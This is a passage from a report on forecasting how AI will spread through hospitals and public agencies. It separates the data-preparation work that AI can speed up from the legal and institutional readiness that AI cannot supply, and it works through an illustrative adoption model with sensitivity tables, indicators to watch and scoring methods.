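AI can already do much of the work caused by incompatible formats, for a few dollars when the tables are simple. People still have to write the rules and descriptions that keep it accurate and check the results that matter. Each hospital typically builds its own conversion to a shared research format, according to *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026), so a cheaper conversion would save the same work at many hospitals.

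AI can help with fragmented data by finding the records that belong together once the files are in one place, but it cannot make a competing hospital or a reluctant agency send its files. Most American family doctors still do not often receive other practices' notes automatically.

AI also cannot recover data that nobody collected, and an estimate is not always good enough, as with the savings of Dutch pensioners. But AI can make future collection cheaper. Software that drafts notes from conversations, which 73 percent of American hospitals use, may record details that doctors used to leave out.

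AI also cannot provide permission that the law withholds, but it can make some rules easier to follow. EnsembleLink and the Brussels assistant both use models that an institution can run on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send personal records to an AI company. Steiner and Bizer's method sent data to OpenAI, which an agency might not be allowed to do with benefit files.

Faster linking could also make the law stricter. Scattered records have protected people's privacy partly because joining them was slow and expensive. Congress blocked a national patient number, but EnsembleLink can search a million records for 1,000 people without one, in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Language models can also guess things people never disclosed. In Florida, the best model inferred voters' race from their names and counties with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 78 percent for a version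 of the usual statistical method that uses full names and counties. Dasanaike also found that models could infer religion and caste in other countries.

Withholding a shared number no longer prevents records from being linked, so lawmakers who want to keep the old level of protection would have to restrict linking itself. American judges have already halted some data sharing between agencies that moved quickly. A broad restriction would stop agencies from using linked records to find people with unclaimed benefits, unless lawmakers wrote an exception, as the Dutch bill does.

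## Putting data readiness into a forecast

A forecast of AI's effect on hospitals and agencies has to separate the data work that AI can speed up from the permission and cooperation that AI cannot supply. Most published AI forecasts do not make this distinction because they include no variable for institutional data.

### What current forecasts assume about institutions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals by 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected this by 2047. To meet this definition, a system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile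 worker in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

These dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent. Multiplying this by the conditional chance for 2050 gives roughly a 40 percent chance of arrival by 2050, and the chance does not reach one half until the later 2050s. The definition also requires only that the system be on sale, so it could be met before any benefits agency had bought the system.

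*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a large survey of AI researchers that asked about deployment as well as capability. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, it was 2116. Slow institutions could account for much of that 69-year gap, but the survey doesn't break it down by cause, and changing the wording of such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

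*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also asked experts what share of American work hours would involve help from generative AI. The median forecast was 4 percent for 2025, 8 percent for 2027 and 18 percent for 2030. Panellists with low forecasts often mentioned "institutional and bureaucratic barriers", while those with high forecasts pointed out that suppliers were building AI into software that offices already used. The forecast combines both effects in a single number for the whole economy, in which an hour with a chatbot counts the same as an hour with a tool that joins records from three agencies.

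Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated AI's capabilities from its economic effects in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and told respondents that these scenarios described what AI could do and that regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay its use. Economists expected annual growth of 3.5 percent in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 2.5 percent in their overall forecasts. Most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less was about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement.

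Health forecasts have the same gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panellists wrote that poverty and inadequate health systems keep deaths high, but no one forecast a measure of health systems.

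Formal models are more explicit about what they leave out. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a loop in which spending on chips and research produces computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. Adjustment costs limit how quickly the economy can build chips and other capital. The model leaves out the time users need to adopt a system that already works. Epoch AI lists data among the omissions, warns that this could make the automation dates too early, and leaves occupational regulation to later versions. It mainly discusses the data developers need for training, so adding such data to the model would not necessarily cover records that a hospital may not open.

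*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports the AI Futures Model's forecast of when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The forecast is based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and the computing power behind it. Hospital records have little effect on that date.

Two models include something like readiness. *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), uses three features of each country: how exposed its industries are to AI, how prepared it is, and its access to data and technologies. The researchers estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Their measure covers whole countries and combines data and technology in a single term. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, they describe the values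 for access as assumptions.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) covers firms. It uses three S-curves in sequence, one for each wave of AI, and penalises firms that are not ready for AI agents. The third curve is 30 percent less steep than the second because agents could not yet do much unaided in tests. Since this reduction accounts for the limits of the technology, it would be wrong to reuse it to account for bad records.

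Capability and readiness belong in separate terms partly because news can change one without changing the other. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. After such a proof, a forecaster should revise the capability term but not the readiness term, because the proof would not make hospital records easier to join.

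### An outcome, a date and a kind of use

A forecast needs an outcome that someone can later count. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a supplier starts selling a model that predicts which discharged patients will return to any hospital in the region within a month. The model needs records from the region's other providers. The outcome is the share of American general hospitals that routinely use the model at the end of 2036, according to a yearly survey. Counting only routine use excludes hospitals that hold a licence but never open the software.

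This is a linked-record use, so its forecast needs a readiness term. General-assistant uses need none, and a forecaster can extend their recent adoption figures along an S-curve. The same method mostly works for document uses, with an allowance for privacy and procurement rules. To forecast AI's total effect on hospitals, the forecaster makes a separate forecast for each kind of use and weights each by its likely share of the eventual benefit.

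### Adoption after readiness

For a linked-record use, let a hospital adopt only after its data are ready. The share that has adopted by year t is then

A(t) = r(0)·F(t) + r(1)·F(t − 1) + … + r(t)·F(0)

Here r(u) is the share of hospitals whose data become ready in year u, with r(0) the share ready at the start. F(s) is the chance that a hospital adopts within s years of becoming ready. The formula counts each group's years from when its data became ready, then adds up the groups.

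The example sets r(0) at 20 percent. Nobody measures readiness for this purpose, so this is a guess between two related figures. In 2023, 43 percent of hospitals often exchanged records and routinely integrated them, while 13 percent of family doctors had ideal exchange of medication data.

If a quarter of the ready hospitals that have not yet adopted do so each year, then F(s) = 1 − 0.75^s. That rate falls between two recent ones. About 15 percent of the hospitals without predictive AI in 2023 had it a year later, and about 43 percent of those without generative AI in their EHR in 2024 had it in 2025.

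By the end of the first year, a quarter of the 20 percent of hospitals that were ready at the start have adopted, or 5 percent of all hospitals. By the end of the second year, 44 percent of that group have adopted (8.8 percent of all hospitals), along with a quarter of the 3.7 percent that became ready during the first year (0.9 percent of all hospitals), for a total of 9.7 percent.

The last input is how fast hospitals become ready. A logistic curve through the shares of hospitals with a basic EHR, 9 percent in 2008 and 76 percent in 2014, takes about 8 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent. A curve through the shares that could exchange records in all four ways, 23 percent in 2014 and 76 percent in 2025, takes about 20 years. The 20-year curve is the better starting point because exchange depends on other institutions, as the readmission model does. A hospital could buy an EHR on its own,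 and the government paid for much of it. The example uses only the slope of the 20-year curve, 0.215 a year, and not its level, because the exchange figures count hospitals that share records only occasionally.

### Letting AI speed up readiness

Better AI should shorten the 20 years, but only by speeding up the part of the work it can do. The bottleneck formula for a process with one fast and one slow part gives the size of the effect. Suppose half of the work of becoming ready is mapping, matching and cleaning, and AI cuts the time for this to a seventh, as Bosch's system did for its experts. The other half is negotiation, approval and checking, which take as long as before. The whole job then goes 1/(0.5/7 + 0.5) = 1.75 times as fast, and the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes about 12 years.

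Applying this factor to the slope of the whole curve assumes that hospitals speed up starting projects as much as finishing them. A faster project doesn't help a hospital that has no budget for it, so 1.75 may be too high. It may also be too low, since cheaper projects attract hospitals that would not otherwise have tried one.

### Adding a chance of legal change

Laws can move the curve suddenly in either direction. The example includes a funded law that takes effect at the end of 2029 and makes hospitals ready at the pace seen when EHR adoption was subsidised. It also includes a restriction on linking records from the same date, after which no more hospitals become ready, though those already ready may continue adopting.

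We can roughly estimate the probability of the helpful law from past legislation. From 2009 to 2026, one federal law, the HITECH Act, clearly sped up the spread of digital records. One such law in 18 years implies about a 16 percent chance of another within three years. That rate is too high because the count starts in the year the law passed. Starting in 1996, when Congress passed HIPAA, lowers the chance to 9 percent. The example uses 15 percent for the helpful law and 10 percent for the restriction, which has even less precedent.

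Forecasters could ask a panel for such numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a similar question, the probability that a major government restricts the release of an AI model.

### Four cases and a weighted forecast

The weights below illustrate the method and are not estimates from data. "Ready" is the share of hospitals whose data are ready, and "using" is the share that has adopted the readmission model.

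| Case | Weight | Ready, 2031 | Using, 2031 | Ready, 2036 | Using, 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: readiness takes 20 years | 35% | 42% | 23% | 68% | 48% |
| AI-assisted: readiness takes 12 years | 40% | 62% | 31% | 91% | 68% |
| Slow until a helpful law in 2029 | 15% | 60% | 26% | 96% | 70% |
| Slow until a restriction in 2029 | 10% | 32% | 22% | 32% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 52% | 26% | 78% | 58% |

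If every hospital's data had been ready at the start, 94 percent would be using the model in 2036. Adoption would have passed 58 percent in about three years, so on these assumptions waiting for data delays reaching that level by roughly seven years.

The forecaster should publish all four outcomes with their weights, because they vary widely around the 58 percent average and none of them equals it. In 2031 the cases are much closer together, between 22 and 31 percent, even though they are by then headed for very different outcomes.

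### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the AI-assisted case, in which 68 percent of hospitals use the model in 2036, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low, central and high values | Using the model in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal change at the end of 2029 | restriction, none, helpful law | 40% to 76% |
| Share of readiness work that AI can speed up | 20%, 50%, 80% | 55% to 84% |
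| Yearly chance that a ready hospital adopts | 15%, 25%, 43% | 53% to 80% |
| Share of hospitals ready at the start | 13%, 20%, 43% | 59% to 82% |
| How many times faster AI does its share | 3, 7, unlimited | 63% to 73% |

The law affects the forecast most. A restriction lowers it by 28 points, while a helpful law adds only 8, because AI has already brought many hospitals close to readiness by then. But a restriction is unlikely, so at a 10 percent weight it lowers the average by only about 3 points. The order of the rows also depends on how wide a range the forecaster gives each assumption.

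The second and last rows matter most for anyone who follows AI progress. If AI did its half of the readiness work instantly, use in 2036 would rise only from 68 to 73 percent. If it could do 80 percent of the work at the old speed, use would rise to 84 percent. A model that matches records a hundred times faster therefore changes the forecast less than one that can take over a step people still do, such as checking doubtful matches or drafting an agreement that both sides' lawyers accept. A forecaster who expects AI to match top professionals before 2036 should raise the share of the work that AI can do, then separately estimate how much of the remainder is waiting for other people's consent.

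The example also assumes that every ready hospital eventually wants the product. If only three quarters ever did, every "using" figure would fall by a quarter.

### Three errors to avoid

The easiest mistake is to count the data delay twice. In one year, 15 percent of the hospitals without predictive AI adopted it, and that percentage is a share of all such hospitals, including any whose data were not ready. Suppose that only 60 percent of them had usable data and that only they could adopt. The chance for a ready hospital was then 15/60, or 25 percent. A forecaster who used 15 percent for F and also made hospitals wait for readiness would predict 53 percent use in 2036 instead of 68 percent.

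Forecasts based on long historical averages can also count the same delay twice. The 45-year average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country already includes delays from bad infrastructure, missing skills, poverty and everything else that slowed it. Adding ten years for untidy records would make sense only if there were evidence that records are a worse problem for AI than such obstacles were for earlier technologies.

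A second mistake is to apply one delay to every use. Suppose that linked-record uses account for 30 percent of AI's eventual benefit to hospitals and the other two kinds for 70 percent. If 90 percent of hospitals have the other two kinds in 2031 and 26 percent have linked-record uses, adoption weighted by benefit is about 71 percent. Applying the linked-record figure to every use would give 26 percent, and ignoring data readiness would give 90 percent.

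Adoption also may not bring benefits. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, workers used generative AI in 1 to 7 percent of all work hours and reported time savings equal to 1.4 percent of hours. Those savings could shorten queues, but only if managers put the time to use. For hospitals, the forecast needs at least two more factors after adoption: the share of adopters whose staff come to rely on the tool, and the change in readmissions when they do. In Wales, four of nine councils made their benefits tool routine. If hospitals did no better, 58 percent adoption would mean 26 percent of hospitals relying on the model. The change in readmissions could still be zero, because a correct prediction prevents a readmission only if someone can help the patient.

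### Indicators to watch

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing a forecast, tied to things people can observe. One of their examples is an AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. For linked records, the most useful triggers concern the records themselves.

In the example, someone who tracked only adoption would learn little in the first three years about which case was coming true. At the end of 2029, before any law took effect, 14 percent of hospitals would be using the model in the slow case and 16 percent in the AI-assisted one. Surveys could hardly detect a two-point gap, especially since large hospital systems decide for many hospitals at once. Readiness would differ more, at 32 percent in the slow case and 44 percent in the AI-assisted one.

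The thresholds in this table are again illustrative.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Change that should move the forecast | What to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals whose software integrates outside records | 79% in 2025, unchanged since 2022 | Gains of three points a year for two years | Speed of readiness |
| Independent hospitals taking part in TEFCA | 25% in 2025 | More than half by 2028 | Speed of readiness, though this covers only the arrival of data |
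| Gap between AI summaries of charts from elsewhere and of the hospital's own charts for nurses | 26% against 33% in 2025 | The gap closes while both grow | Share ready at the start |
| Staff time that AI saves on data preparation, including checks | A seventh of the old time at Bosch, without a controlled trial | Controlled trials in hospitals or agencies | Share of the work that AI can speed up |
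| Laws, decrees and court orders on linking | Dutch bill through the lower house; European secondary use due in 2029 | A power takes effect, or a court suspends one | Weights of the legal cases |

A forecaster should date a law from when institutions can first act under it, because the rules for laws on information blocking and open data came years after the laws passed. The forecaster should also record when funding arrives. A right to link records belongs in the slow case until there is money for staff to do the linking.

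Two other indicators can mislead. Benchmark scores on well-documented databases are a poor guide to how AI will perform at agencies that lack documentation, and survey respondents may complain more about data as their institutions start to use AI, even if the data has not got worse.

### Scoring the forecast

Before scoring a forecast, the forecaster has to specify the data series and how to handle any revisions by its owner. Murphy and colleagues showed their panel a starting figure of 2 percent for the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in September 2024. A later version of the underlying study implied 4.1 percent for November 2024. The median expert had forecast 4 percent for 2025, a level the revised series had already reached before the survey began. The forecast had looked like a doubling within about a year, but it implied no growth on the revised series.

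For each such question, the panel gives the three values that the outcome has a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of falling below. The usual score for such forecasts is the pinball loss. If x is the forecast for quantile q and y is the outcome, the loss is q(y − x) when y is above x, and (1 − q)(x − y) when it is below. The total score is the sum of the three losses, and lower is better.

For work hours in 2030, the typical expert gave 9, 18 and 28.4 percent, and the typical member of the public gave 6.1, 10 and 14 percent.

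| If the true figure for 2030 is | Experts' loss | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| 18% | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 12.5 | 28.0 |

The experts' wider range worsens their score even when their median is exactly right, but it protects them from a very bad score if they are wrong.

Whether a helpful law takes effect is a yes-or-no question, and the standard measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a law takes effect, 0 if not). A 15 percent forecast scores 0.02 if no law takes effect and 0.72 if one does. Each country provides at most one such event, so a forecaster needs similar questions about many countries or states before the average score is very informative.

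The four hospital cases can be hard to score because they don't cover every outcome. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* raises a similar objection to the expert panel, whose respondents had to choose among three scenarios for AI progress and could not answer "none of these." In the hospital forecast, AI could speed up readiness and a restriction could then stop it. That combination ends at 40 percent in 2036, a figure that appears in none of the four cases. Forecasters can avoid the problem by keeping some weight for combinations or by scoring the predicted share of hospitals instead of the labels.

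Each step in the forecast needs its own score. Hospitals might become ready more slowly than forecast while ready hospitals adopt AI faster, and the two errors could cancel in the final figure. The forecaster would look accurate and would then repeat both mistakes in a forecast about benefits agencies, where they might not cancel. Scoring readiness in 2029, adoption among ready hospitals in 2031, and the change in readmissions later would reveal both errors, provided that a survey covers both data and AI use at the same hospitals.

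Finally, the forecaster needs a simpler model to compare with the readiness model. A plain S-curve, fitted to the first few years of adoption without any information about data, is easy to make and requires fewer guesses. The forecaster can publish forecasts from both models in advance for several linked-record uses, with a few document uses as controls. The readiness model's extra terms are worth keeping if it has the lower loss on the linked-record uses, but not if the plain curve does as well.
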